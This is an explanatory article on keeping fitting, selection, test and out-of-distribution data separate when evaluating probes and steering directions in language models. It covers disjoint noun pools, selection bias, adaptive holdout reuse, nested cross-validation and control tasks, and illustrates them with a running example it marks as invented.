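# Keeping fitting, selection, test and out-of-distribution data apart: disjoint word sets and longer lists in evaluation design

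## What are the four phases, and what is a payload?

Researchers who study how language models work often build a small component on top of a model, such as a classifier that reads some property from the model's internal numbers, and then claim that the component captures something general. Supporting that claim requires data that played no part in building the component. One way to get such data is to divide the items into four phases, each a set reserved for one use. FIT is for estimating the component, SELECT is for choosing among versions of it, TEST is for a single final measurement, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) phase is for a measurement on items that differ from the earlier ones in a planned way. In the design described here, each phase has its own words, and the OOD phase also has longer lists.

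### One item and its parts

In the prompt "List: plum, anchor, violin, rope. The third item is", the correct continuation is "violin". The task is to pick a noun by its position. The four nouns are the payload, the content words that a researcher can swap for others without changing the task. If "kettle" replaces "violin", the right answer becomes "kettle", but the rule for finding it stays the same. The fixed wording around the nouns is the template. "Third" is not payload, because replacing it with "second" changes the question.

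Other tasks can also be divided into a template and a payload. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". The names are the payload, and the store and the drink belong to the template. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gives models short lists of facts about who eats what, so both the people and the foods are payload.

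The payload vocabulary of a phase is the pool of words from which a researcher draws the payloads for that phase. Here, "payload" always refers to nouns in the text. In computer security, the word means the malicious content of an attack, and in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) it means information that a model fetches internally using a pointer and an address.

### What researchers estimate and what they choose

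A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long row of numbers. It passes these rows through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. The numbers for one token after a given layer are called the activations, or hidden state, at that point. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The official 160-million-parameter model that Dahiya and Blondin study has 144 heads in all.

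A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. One could train a probe on the last token of the list item to predict whether the question concerns the second noun or the third. A high score would show that the information is present at that token, but not that the model uses it. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, give the example of a sentence about cats. A probe may correctly predict "plural" from the hidden state, but that doesn't show whether plurality causes the model to write "run" instead of "runs".

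To find out, researchers use an intervention, which means they change the activations and look at the effect on the output. If they change the state from plural to singular and the verb becomes singular too, the property probably helps determine the verb. This isn't certain, because an intervention may also disturb other properties or change the intended one incompletely, a concern that Khorasani and colleagues take from earlier work.

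A simple intervention adds a direction to a model's activations. A direction is a row of numbers, as long as the row of activations, and a multiplier called its strength determines how far the addition moves the activations. If there are 3,000 activations, the direction has 3,000 parameters. The researcher estimates them all from data by a fixed calculation, such as taking an average, without trying out different values for each one. The researcher does try several layers and strengths, and keeps the combination that works best. Each candidate combination, for example layer 12 with strength 3, is called a setting.

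Two recent studies divide the work this way. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) fits directions at every layer, uses scores to choose a layer, and freezes that choice before testing. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a setting consists of the layer that supplies the direction, the layer that receives it, and the strength. The paper chooses all three using only validation questions and scores the result on different questions.

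Estimating and choosing are better done on different items because the FIT items have already shaped the directions. Comparing settings on those same items would favour whichever direction best matched their peculiarities. The line between the two steps is still partly a convention, since a layer number picked by its score comes from the data just as an average does, and either can reflect accidents of the items used.

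### From three sets to four phases

FIT, SELECT and TEST correspond to the training, validation and test sets used in machine learning. Validation data are also called development data. The OOD phase corresponds to an out-of-distribution test set, which many studies lack.

Checking a prediction rule on data that did not produce it is older than machine learning. In a 1931 educational study, S. C. Larson split a sample at random to see how much worse a regression predicted for people whose data had not been used to fit it. Mervyn Stone's 1974 paper on cross-validation, the method of leaving out parts of the data in turn, had both "choice" and "assessment" in its title and treated them as separate problems. Brian Ripley's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks* (1996) describes the three sets in their present form: one for fitting a classifier's parameters, one for tuning it (his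 example is the number of hidden units in a neural network), and one only for assessing the fully specified classifier.

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) gives a stricter rule for statistical hypothesis tests. In a data-splitting test, the selection stage uses only one part of the data and the inference stage uses only the other. The rule doesn't restrict what each part contains, so both may be drawn at random from a single collection, as they usually are in an ordinary three-way split. The test score then supports a claim about more data of the same kind.

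To test broader claims, researchers began to build test sets that deliberately differ from the training data. The SCAN benchmark (2018) held out, among other things, commands that required longer sequences of actions than those in training, and WILDS (2021) used shifts such as a change of hospital or camera location. Researchers could now choose a setting on either of two kinds of data, a decision the older scheme had not required. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor readings, compares the options. Choosing on held-out data from the training domains may yield a setting that does poorly after the shift, because the validation data resemble the training data rather than the shifted test data. Choosing on the shifted test data avoids this but lets information from the test influence the choice, so *HAROOD* does not count it as a valid way to benchmark. The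 four-phase design accepts the risk of choosing a setting that does poorly after the shift. SELECT differs from FIT only in its words, and if the chosen setting does badly on longer lists, the low score is part of the finding.

### A running example

The following study and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a model represents positions in a list independently of the words that fill them. She collects 480 common nouns and divides them at random into four pools of 120, one for each phase. Lists have 4 to 6 nouns in FIT, SELECT and TEST, and 8 to 12 in OOD. All four phases use the same template. A pool of 120 nouns gives nearly 200 million different ordered lists of four, so she is more likely to run short of nouns than of lists.

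Before computing anything, she fixes the pools and defines success. She will ask the model for the second item of a list, add a direction to its activations, and count a success if it answers with the third item instead. With the list above, the unchanged model should say "anchor" and the altered one should say "violin".

In FIT she runs the model twice on each list, once ending with "The second item is" and once with "The third item is". Both times she records the activations at the last token after each of 20 layers. For every layer she subtracts the former from the latter and averages over all FIT lists:

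direction at a layer = average over FIT lists of (activations for "third" − activations for "second")

Within one list, this difference reflects both the change of question and the change of answer, for example from "anchor" to "violin". Since the answers vary from list to list, their effect should largely cancel in the average. This gives her 20 directions, one per layer. She may not recompute them afterwards with other lists or a different formula.

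In SELECT, the researcher tries each of the 20 directions at 5 strengths and scores all 100 settings on the same new lists from the second pool. If layer 12 with strength 3 scores best, she keeps that setting and drops the other 99. She doesn't use its SELECT score as the study's result, because the best of 100 scores tends to overstate the setting's true performance (selection bias). After SELECT, she can no longer change the layer, the strength, or anything else that could affect the score, including the template wording, the treatment of garbled answers, and the rule for leaving out items.

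This design does not refit the winning version after SELECT, so the direction she scores in TEST is the same one that won in SELECT. Many practitioners would refit it on the FIT and SELECT data together to use all the items. That is not an error, and it would leave TEST untouched.

TEST comes next and uses the third pool, with lists of the usual length. She scores the one remaining setting once and reports the score whatever it is. If she changes the strength to 4 because the score is disappointing, she has used TEST as a second SELECT and needs another 120 nouns for a valid test.

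For the OOD phase, she draws lists of 8 to 12 nouns from the fourth pool and scores the same direction, at the same layer and strength, with the same pair of questions. She does not retune the strength for the longer lists. She can run either TEST or the OOD phase first, as long as she makes every choice before seeing either score.

| Phase | Usual name | Nouns | List length | What the researcher does | Closed afterwards |
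|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | training set | pool 1 | 4–6 | estimates 20 directions | the directions |
| SELECT | validation or development set | pool 2 | 4–6 | compares 100 settings | layer, strength, wording, scoring rules |
| TEST | test set | pool 3 | 4–6 | scores one setting once | the TEST score |
| OOD | out-of-distribution test set | pool 4 | 8–12 | scores the same setting | the OOD score |

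None of the 120 nouns in TEST occurs in FIT or SELECT, so a direction that depended on the particular FIT nouns should do worse in TEST, even before the lists get longer. The OOD phase uses another set of new nouns and longer lists. Comparing the OOD score with the TEST score therefore gives a better measure of the effect of length than comparing the OOD score with performance on the FIT lists. The FIT comparison would mix the effect of length with that of new words, and with the advantage that any component has on the items that produced it. A little of the difference between OOD and TEST may still come from the nouns, since one pool can happen to be harder than the other, but the nouns were divided at random, so neither pool is harder by design.

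### Precedents for the parts

The scheme is best understood as a combination of established practices under four convenient names, rather than one person's method. The real experiment closest to the running example is Zhou's, which uses calibration contexts to average the change in a model's hidden state when the question moves from one fact in a list to another. Zhou chose the layer for each model using separate word sets, then measured the effect on 64 new ones. With four facts in a list, adding the average change made the model answer with the intended fact in 84.1% of cases for a Qwen model, 53.9% for a Gemma model and 36.2% for a Llama model. Adding random directions of equal length did so in at most 0.01% of cases.

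Those percentages are easier to interpret next to a ceiling, the best score the procedure allows on the same items. Zhou measured one by adding the change computed within the tested list itself, which succeeded in 96.9%, 96.4% and 91.9% of cases. The Llama direction therefore carried over to new words in well under half of the cases in which the list-specific change worked. Without separate word sets, we couldn't tell how much of the effect comes from the order of the facts and how much from the names and foods used to compute the average.

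*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) comes nearest to the first three phases in name and function. It uses a development split to build each estimator and a selection split to freeze the remaining choices, such as where to intervene, and it analyses each test split once. But its items are multiple-choice questions, and it assigns whole questions to phases. Unlike the payload pools, this split does not keep the phases' vocabularies apart.

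FIT need not come before SELECT. When the component is a set of attention heads, researchers may choose the heads first and then use other data to estimate the values needed for the final measurement. Dahiya and Blondin tested every head on one split, ranked the survivors on another and froze the resulting set. They then divided the remaining material into two groups with no names or templates in common. They used one group to estimate each chosen head's average output and the other for the evaluation, in which that average replaced the head's actual output. This separation is stricter than in the running example, where all phases share a template. *ObserverBench* (2026) likewise uses one bank of prompts to pick its heads and another to confirm their effect.

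Some studies divide their data into fewer separate sets. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) uses the same 20,250 development questions to fit probes and to choose their settings. Its final evaluation uses a sealed set of 8,517 questions and reports separately on 3,767 of them, which come from two benchmarks it treats as out-of-distribution. Benchmarks can differ in many respects at once, so this shift is harder to specify than a change from lists of 4 to 6 nouns to lists of 8 to 12.

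*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) uses a planned shift of this more exact kind. The researchers divided their examples 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, and crossed six levels of degradation in one input with six in the other, giving 36 combinations. For the out-of-distribution protocol, they trained and validated on the 11 combinations in which at most one input was degraded, then tested on the 25 in which both were. The in-distribution protocol used all 36 for both training and testing, so its scores come from predictors trained on different data. In the running example, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores come from the same frozen direction, so a difference between them cannot come from a difference in fitting.

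The withheld material can also be familiar words in new positions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses lists of five words and, for each position, withholds 10 nouns for out-of-distribution validation and a different 10 for out-of-distribution testing. No noun is withheld from more than one position. By contrast, a noun from the TEST pool of the running example is new in every position.

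## Why do choices need data of their own?

Fitting and selection can each make a score overstate a component's true performance. The fitted parameters partly match accidents of the FIT items, which inflates the FIT score even if there is only one setting. When there are several, the one that scores highest on the SELECT items usually does so partly by chance, so its SELECT score is inflated even though those items played no part in the fitting.

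### Optimism from fitting

The first effect depends on how freely the parameters can adapt. A linear probe, for example, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A probe on 3,000 activations has 3,000 weights, so barring coincidences in the activations, it can exactly reproduce any labels on up to 3,000 items. If a researcher labelled the items by tossing a coin, the probe could score 100% in FIT but would still score about 50% on new items.

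An average adapts much less to its data. If the researcher in the running example averages over 200 FIT lists, each list contributes 1/200 of the direction, including its own change of answer, so the direction has a very small advantage on those lists. With only 5 lists, each would contribute a fifth, and the advantage could be large.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained neural networks directly on the test items as a check. The networks reached 100% accuracy on those items in two image benchmarks and between 98.9% and 100% in three language tasks. Using the test items only to choose among networks trained on other data raised the scores far less.

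### The best of 100 equal settings

To isolate the effect of choosing, suppose that all 100 settings in the running example have a true accuracy of 50%, so there is nothing to choose between them. The researcher scores each one on 100 SELECT lists. The standard error of a score, which is its typical distance from the true accuracy, is

standard error = sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

Any one setting has about a 3% chance of scoring 60% or more. If the 100 scores are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is about 94%. The scores roughly follow a normal curve, so the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, and the winning setting should score near 62.5%.

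On fresh lists, the winner's expected score is 50% again, because its higher score came from the lists she happened to draw for SELECT. If she reported the 62.5%, she would be claiming a 12.5-point improvement over the other settings that doesn't exist.

With 400 lists, the standard error halves to 2.5 points and the expected best score falls to about 56%. Trying more settings raises the expected best score, but slowly. The entries below show that score when every setting has a true accuracy of 50% and the scores are independent.

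| SELECT lists | 10 settings | 100 settings | 1,000 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.7% | 62.5% | 66.2% |
| 400 | 53.8% | 56.3% | 58.1% |
| 1,600 | 51.9% | 53.1% | 54.1% |

Real settings are rarely independent. Layer 12 with strength 3 and layer 12 with strength 4 use the same direction and will mostly succeed on the same lists. If the SELECT lists happen to be easy, both scores rise together. Luck affects which setting scores best only when it differs between settings. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the expected excess of the best score is multiplied by sqrt(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, from 12.5 points to about 6. With 100 identical settings, choosing the best is the same as scoring one setting once, so there is no selection bias.

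The bias also shrinks when one setting is clearly better than the rest. With 400 lists, a setting with a true accuracy of 70% would almost always beat 99 settings at 50%, even without luck. Selection bias is worst when the settings are about equally good, including when none of them works.

Noise in SELECT can also lead the researcher to choose an inferior setting. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with an artificial classification problem. They kept one training set fixed and chose the settings 100 times, each time with a new validation set. When the validation sets had 64 items, the chosen settings varied widely, and some gave classifiers that fitted the training data much too closely or much too loosely. With 256 items, the choices clustered more tightly around the best values. A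 separate TEST phase would reveal that a badly chosen setting performs poorly, but only a larger SELECT phase or fewer candidates would make a bad choice less likely.

### A bound for a fixed list of settings

The calculation so far gives an average under convenient assumptions. A researcher may also want a limit that holds with high probability, whatever the true accuracies and correlations are. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one for a single setting. If she scores it on n independently drawn lists, then

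probability that the score is off by t or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

For k settings she can add up the k probabilities, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. This step is called the union bound. It gives 2k × exp(−2nt²) as a limit on the probability that any of the k scores is off by t or more. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability d and solving for t gives

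error of every score ≤ sqrt(ln(2k/d) / (2n)), with probability at least 1 − d

With 100 settings, 1,000 lists and d = 0.05, the logarithm of 4,000 is about 8.3. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.064. With probability at least 95%, all 100 scores, including the winner's, are within 6.4 points of the true accuracies. The expected excess of the best of 100 equal and independent settings on 1,000 lists is smaller, about 4 points. The limit depends on the number of settings only through a logarithm, so 10,000 settings would raise it only to 8 points.

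For one setting the same formula gives 4.3 points, which is the limit for a TEST phase of 1,000 lists. If the researcher moved those lists into SELECT, she would have 2,000 SELECT lists and no TEST phase, and the limit for all 100 settings would be 4.6 points, nearly as good. The main advantage of TEST is that its limit doesn't depend on k, so she doesn't have to remember every setting she tried or prove that she listed them all in advance.

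Both limits assume independent lists and apply to new lists from the same source. A thousand lists of 4 to 6 nouns from a pool of 120 use each noun about 40 times. If a direction works unusually well with the nouns in one pool, testing on more lists from that pool will not reveal it.

### When earlier scores shape later settings

Suppose that after scoring the 100 settings, the researcher builds another by adding together the directions that did best. The union bound covers only settings that she fixed before seeing any score, and this one depends on the scores. With a different sample of SELECT lists, other directions could have done best, and she would have built something else. To cover the new setting, k would have to include every combination that she might have built, so raising it from 100 to 101 is not enough.

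Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much a score can be inflated when the holdout data is also used for selection. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept an attribute only if it correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. About 500 attributes should pass by chance. A classifier that added up 500 of the chosen attributes, each with the appropriate sign, scored over 63% on the holdout items because it combined many small chance correlations with the holdout labels.

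We can still get a useful bound by counting answers instead of settings. If the researcher's next step depends only on the answers she has received so far, the number of possible sequences of answers limits the number of settings she could reach. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use this argument for AI agents that search for better models. In the running example, detailed scores make the bound too loose to be useful. With 1,000 lists, each score can take 1,001 values, and 100 rounds allow so many sequences that the bound is about 59 points. If she learns only whether each new setting beats the best one so far, the bound is about 19 points. Bertran and colleagues also cap the number of improvements. With 5,000 validation items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, their bound is about 4.7 points at the last improvement.

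The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues limits what the researcher learns in another way. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, has access to both the training and holdout items, while she sees only the training items and the algorithm's answers. When she submits a setting, the algorithm compares the setting's average score on the two sets. If the difference is below a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training score, so she learns only that the two scores roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

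The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that replacing any one holdout item would barely change the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal little about particular items, so she can't use them to tailor a setting to those items. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the random-data experiment, and it still found a good classifier when Dwork and colleagues added 20 attributes that did predict the label.

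In theory, the number of questions a reusable holdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of items in it, provided the number of times the researcher overfits grows more slowly than the square of the number of items. But the constants in the proof are large. For 100 settings, a tolerance of 10 points, a budget of 10 overfits and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires about 14 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues say these parameter values are not meant to be applied directly, and they used less demanding ones in their experiment. A researcher who can generate new lists will usually find it easier to draw another noun pool than to run a reusable holdout.

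### How large is the effect in practice?

Cawley and Talbot's 2010 paper is a standard source for the view that selection bias is a serious problem. On 13 benchmark data sets, they tuned a classifier that had only two adjustable settings. They first tuned it once on all the data and then estimated its error by cross-validation. They then compared this with repeating the tuning inside every round of cross-validation, without the items used for scoring. The first method understated the error on every data set, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. These biases are small, but Cawley and Talbot point out that competing classifiers often differ by no more than that. The three largest biases came from data sets with 200 training items or fewer.

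In 2019 two studies suggested that machine learning researchers had worried too much about reusing test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that had been in use for years. According to Fregonara and colleagues' summary, accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one benchmark and by 11 to 14% on the other, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. Recent gains largely carried over to the new test sets, which one would not expect if researchers had mainly been fitting chance features of the old ones.

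Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of new images by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle usually divides each test set at random into a public part, on which competitors see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that competitors had overfitted the public part. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the possible overfitting was typically below 1 percentage point, even with up to 35,000 submissions.

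The exceptions had unusual test data. One competition had a public test set of 90 items, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The second case resembles many lists made from a few nouns, because the items provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against this kind of overfitting.

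These results conflict with Cawley and Talbot's less than they seem to. Among the Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions, 35,247, had 249,344 public test items. For a fixed list of that many submissions, the Hoeffding and union bound limits the error in measured accuracy to about half a point. But test set size can't explain everything. A speech recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, for which the limit is 4.7 points, yet its best submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public one. Similarity between models is probably another reason. Fregonara and colleagues cite Mania and colleagues (2019), who found that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions. Choosing the best of thousands of similar submissions may therefore inflate its score no more than choosing the best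 of a much smaller number of independent ones.

In 2026, Fregonara and colleagues tested the effect of choosing a model by its test score. They trained 36,000 models, including transformers adapted to three language tasks. In each run they drew 30 configurations at random, then chose one by its validation score and one by its test score. The two choices matched in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, but in only 13% on a paraphrase-detection task. In their main comparison, the average gain from choosing on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The models' rankings hardly changed when all were selected the same way. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly.

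That conclusion suits leaderboards better than studies of a single component. The researcher in the running example wants to know how often her direction works, which she can't learn from a stable ranking of directions. Comparing the gain with the variation between runs also understates the problem, because that variation averages out over repeated runs and selection bias, which always raises the score, does not. Even rankings can be distorted if some methods have more chances than others to score well by luck. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut in which researchers tune on five samples of a data set and reuse the median settings for all the others. The shortcut significantly favoured one of two classifiers on 5 of the 13 data sets. A direction chosen from 100 candidates has a similar unfair advantage over a probe with only one setting if the two are compared on their SELECT scores.

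Recent work on language-model benchmarks is less reassuring about determined optimisation. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked copies of four benchmarks that each combine several tasks. They submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two language models should answer a prompt, then used the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. One version of the feedback revealed a submission's average score across all tasks only when that average set a new record. The other revealed a submission's separate task scores whenever no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

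Allouah and Duchi compared the leading score on the reused items with the corresponding score on held-out items. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the 90th percentile of the largest gap was 4.1 points with the simpler feedback and 8.4 points with the richer feedback. The attacker came first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones in 49% of trials with the simpler feedback and 95% with the richer feedback. Most of these attacks used 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, the attacks show that a benchmark isn't safe just because it has had little overfitting in the past.

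Bertran and colleagues had AI agents search for good models on eight data sets, then gave other agents a summary of at most 32 or 64 tokens describing what had worked. The new agents largely reproduced the results without seeing the validation data, which suggests that the original gains were real. In a separate experiment, they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new record, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. New agents given a short summary could not reproduce those advantages.

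None of the 2026 studies measures how much ordinary development has inflated the published scores on language-model benchmarks, but the size of the data matters more for the design described here. A study that compares 100 settings on a few hundred lists is much closer in size to Cawley and Talbot's small data sets than to a Kaggle competition with 250,000 test items.

### One SELECT phase or nested cross-validation?

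Setting items aside for SELECT and TEST leaves fewer for FIT, which is a problem when items are scarce. Nested cross-validation reduces this problem by using each item for different purposes in different rounds. Suppose a researcher has 400 independent items and divides them into five groups of 80. She sets one group aside and does all her fitting and choosing on the other 320, comparing settings by cross-validation within those items. She then refits the best setting on all 320 and scores it on the 80 she set aside. She does this for each group in turn and averages the five scores.

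Every item now counts toward the final score, and each is scored by a version that was fitted and selected without it. If the true accuracy is near 50%, a score based on 400 items has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, compared with 5 points for a single split that reserved 100 items for TEST. The 2.5-point figure is only approximate, because the five rounds of nested cross-validation share most of their fitting data. Cawley and Talbot note that no unbiased estimate exists for the variance of a cross-validation score.

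Nested cross-validation takes more computation. With four inner rounds in each of the five outer ones, she has to score 100 settings 20 times, which makes 2,000 scorings instead of 100. She must also choose by a fixed rule. If she adjusts the candidates for the second outer round after seeing the results of the first, items she has already used for scoring influence the choice. Simpler forms of cross-validation also require a fixed rule. Dwork and colleagues point out that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap, another way of resampling data, would have prevented the overfitting in their experiment.

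Nested cross-validation also scores the whole procedure of fitting and choosing, rather than a single direction. The first outer round might choose layer 12 with strength 3 and the second layer 9 with strength 5, and the final score averages over both. A researcher needs this average if she wants to recommend the procedure to others, especially when each item requires expensive human labelling. To claim that one particular direction represents list position, she needs a score for that direction, which she can get from a frozen setting with its own TEST phase.

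In the running example, new lists are easy to make but nouns are limited. Nested cross-validation would therefore have to divide the nouns into groups, since dividing the lists would put the same nouns on both sides. If she had too few nouns for four pools, she could also combine the two approaches. She would merge the FIT and SELECT pools, choose a setting by cross-validation over groups of nouns, refit the direction with that setting on the merged pool, and score that one direction on an unused TEST pool.

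## What does a change of words test?

If TEST reused the FIT nouns in new lists, the component could score well by capturing the intended relation, such as position in a list, or by capturing facts about particular words that happened to go with that relation in FIT. Giving every phase its own nouns rules out the second explanation, since whatever the component has stored about "violin" is useless in lists that never contain it.

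### A probe that remembers nouns

Suppose the researcher in the running example trains a probe on the activations at each noun to predict whether that noun is third in its list. For simplicity, every list has five nouns, and all 120 FIT nouns appear equally often. Because of a bug in the script that generates the lists, 30 of the nouns are third in 80% of their appearances, and the other 90 are never third.

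A probe could ignore position and answer "third" for any of the 30 nouns. Those nouns fill a quarter of all places in the lists, and a fifth of those places are not third, so the probe would be wrong in 5% of cases and right in 95%. Always answering "not third" would be right in only 80%. A noun is usually easy to identify from the activations at it, so a probe can easily learn this rule.

Testing on nouns from another pool would expose the mistake, because the probe has learned nothing about them and should score no better than 80%. New lists from the same script would not expose it, because the same 30 nouns would again be in third position.

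Changing the words works only if their order is random. If the 30 nouns were all musical instruments, the probe could learn to answer "third" for any instrument. If the script also put the TEST pool's instruments in third place, the probe could still score 95% on words absent from its fitting data.

A fitted direction can pick up words in the same way. If "violin" is the third noun in a tenth of the FIT lists, then a tenth of the lists in the average contribute a shift towards the answer "violin". To measure how much the words matter, the researcher can score the frozen component on fresh lists of FIT nouns as well as on TEST. All of these lists are new to the component, so a gap between the two scores suggests that the change of words caused it. With the faulty script, the gap for the probe would be about 15 points.

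### Lexical memorisation and control tasks

In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined classifiers that take two words and decide whether the first is a kind of the second, as "cat" is a kind of "animal". If "animal" comes second in many true training pairs, a classifier can accept every pair that ends in "animal" without comparing the two words. Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation. To prevent it, they divided the vocabulary so that no word occurred in both the training and the test pairs.

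The division did not make the classifiers learn the relation. Across five data sets, classifiers given only the second word often did about as well as those given both. They had learned to recognise words that typically name a category, which is a property of a single word. When Levy and colleagues joined words from different true pairs, such as "cat" with "furniture", the classifiers accepted many of the false combinations. The instrument problem therefore also occurs in real data. Testing on new words prevents a component from using what it learned about individual words, but the component can still use what it learned about a type of word.

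*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising repeated words, instead of removing them. Its control task gives each distinct word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. The label is unrelated to grammar or meaning, so the probe has to learn it word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

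They trained probes on nearly 40,000 sentences to predict each word's part of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The scores below are percentages, and selectivity is in percentage points.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

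The network with 1,000 hidden units scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on parts of speech and more than 21 points higher on random labels. Its score of 97.3% on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the network can learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training, slightly lowered the large network's selectivity, to 4.1.

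The control task could also change what a researcher chooses in SELECT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer of ELMo and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may score slightly higher on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read from that layer.

A control task is uninformative when the training and test nouns come from separate pools. A probe can learn a word's random label only if that word appears in training, so every probe scores at chance on new words, however good it is at memorising. To measure how much a probe can memorise, a researcher should run the control task on fresh lists of FIT nouns.

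Later work questions whether a high control score is always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that reads a property by prompting the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other results pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. Activations that identify a word do contain what is needed to look up its label, so the score depends on both the probe and the activations.

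Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that follow no rule take more bits to transmit, even when a probe learns to reproduce them accurately. Voita and Titov report that their measure, unlike selectivity, does not depend on tuning the probe's settings.

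A control task can be based on position instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when the researchers insert it elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes reported in the main text beat the shuffled control.

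### New to the component, familiar to the model

The TEST nouns are new to the component but not to the language model, because they appeared in its pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. A good TEST score shows that the component works for other nouns in that text, but not that the model could find the third item in a list of words absent from it.

Pretraining also gives related words similar activations. A probe that has learned to output "third" for "violin" may do the same for "cello", even though "cello" never occurred in FIT. Separate pools therefore protect less against memorisation than expected if each pool contains near neighbours of words in the others.

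Invented words such as "blicket" would be newer to the model, but a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) usually breaks them into several pieces, and the model may process them differently from ordinary nouns. If the score fell, the researcher would not know whether the component depended on the FIT nouns or the model had trouble with invented words.

### Building the pools

The researcher can prevent much of this when she builds the pools. She first groups inflected forms such as "rope" and "ropes", spelling variants, and close synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", so that each group stays within one phase. She has to judge which words are too close to separate. She might put "violin" and "cello" in different groups if she has few nouns, or in the same group if her claim depends on ruling out resemblance between words in different phases.

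Then she looks up each noun's category (such as food or tool), its frequency (ideally in the model's own training data), and the number of tokens it takes. She counts tokens with the preceding space included, because many tokenizers treat a word differently at the start of a text. The simplest way to match token count is to keep only single-token nouns.

With 480 groups that contribute one noun each, she could divide the nouns into 20 cells using four frequency bands and five categories. If each cell holds 24 nouns, she randomly assigns six from every cell to each pool, so each pool again has 120. Any other members of a group either stay out of the study or go to the same pool as the group's chosen noun. The plain random division in the original example can leave the pools uneven by chance. If 40 of the 480 nouns are rare, each pool would receive 10 on average, but the number typically varies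 by two or three.

The table shows how each property can mislead her if she does not control it. A false drop is a lower TEST score caused by something other than the component's dependence on FIT words. A false success is a TEST score that stays high even though the component depends on FIT words or another shortcut.

| Property | False drop | False success |
|---|---|---|
| Inflected forms | "Rope" and "ropes" occur in one TEST list, and the model gives the wrong form | The component applies what it learned about "rope" in FIT to "ropes" in TEST |
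| Synonyms | "Sofa" and "couch" occur in one TEST list, and the model confuses them | The component treats "sofa" in TEST like "couch" in FIT |
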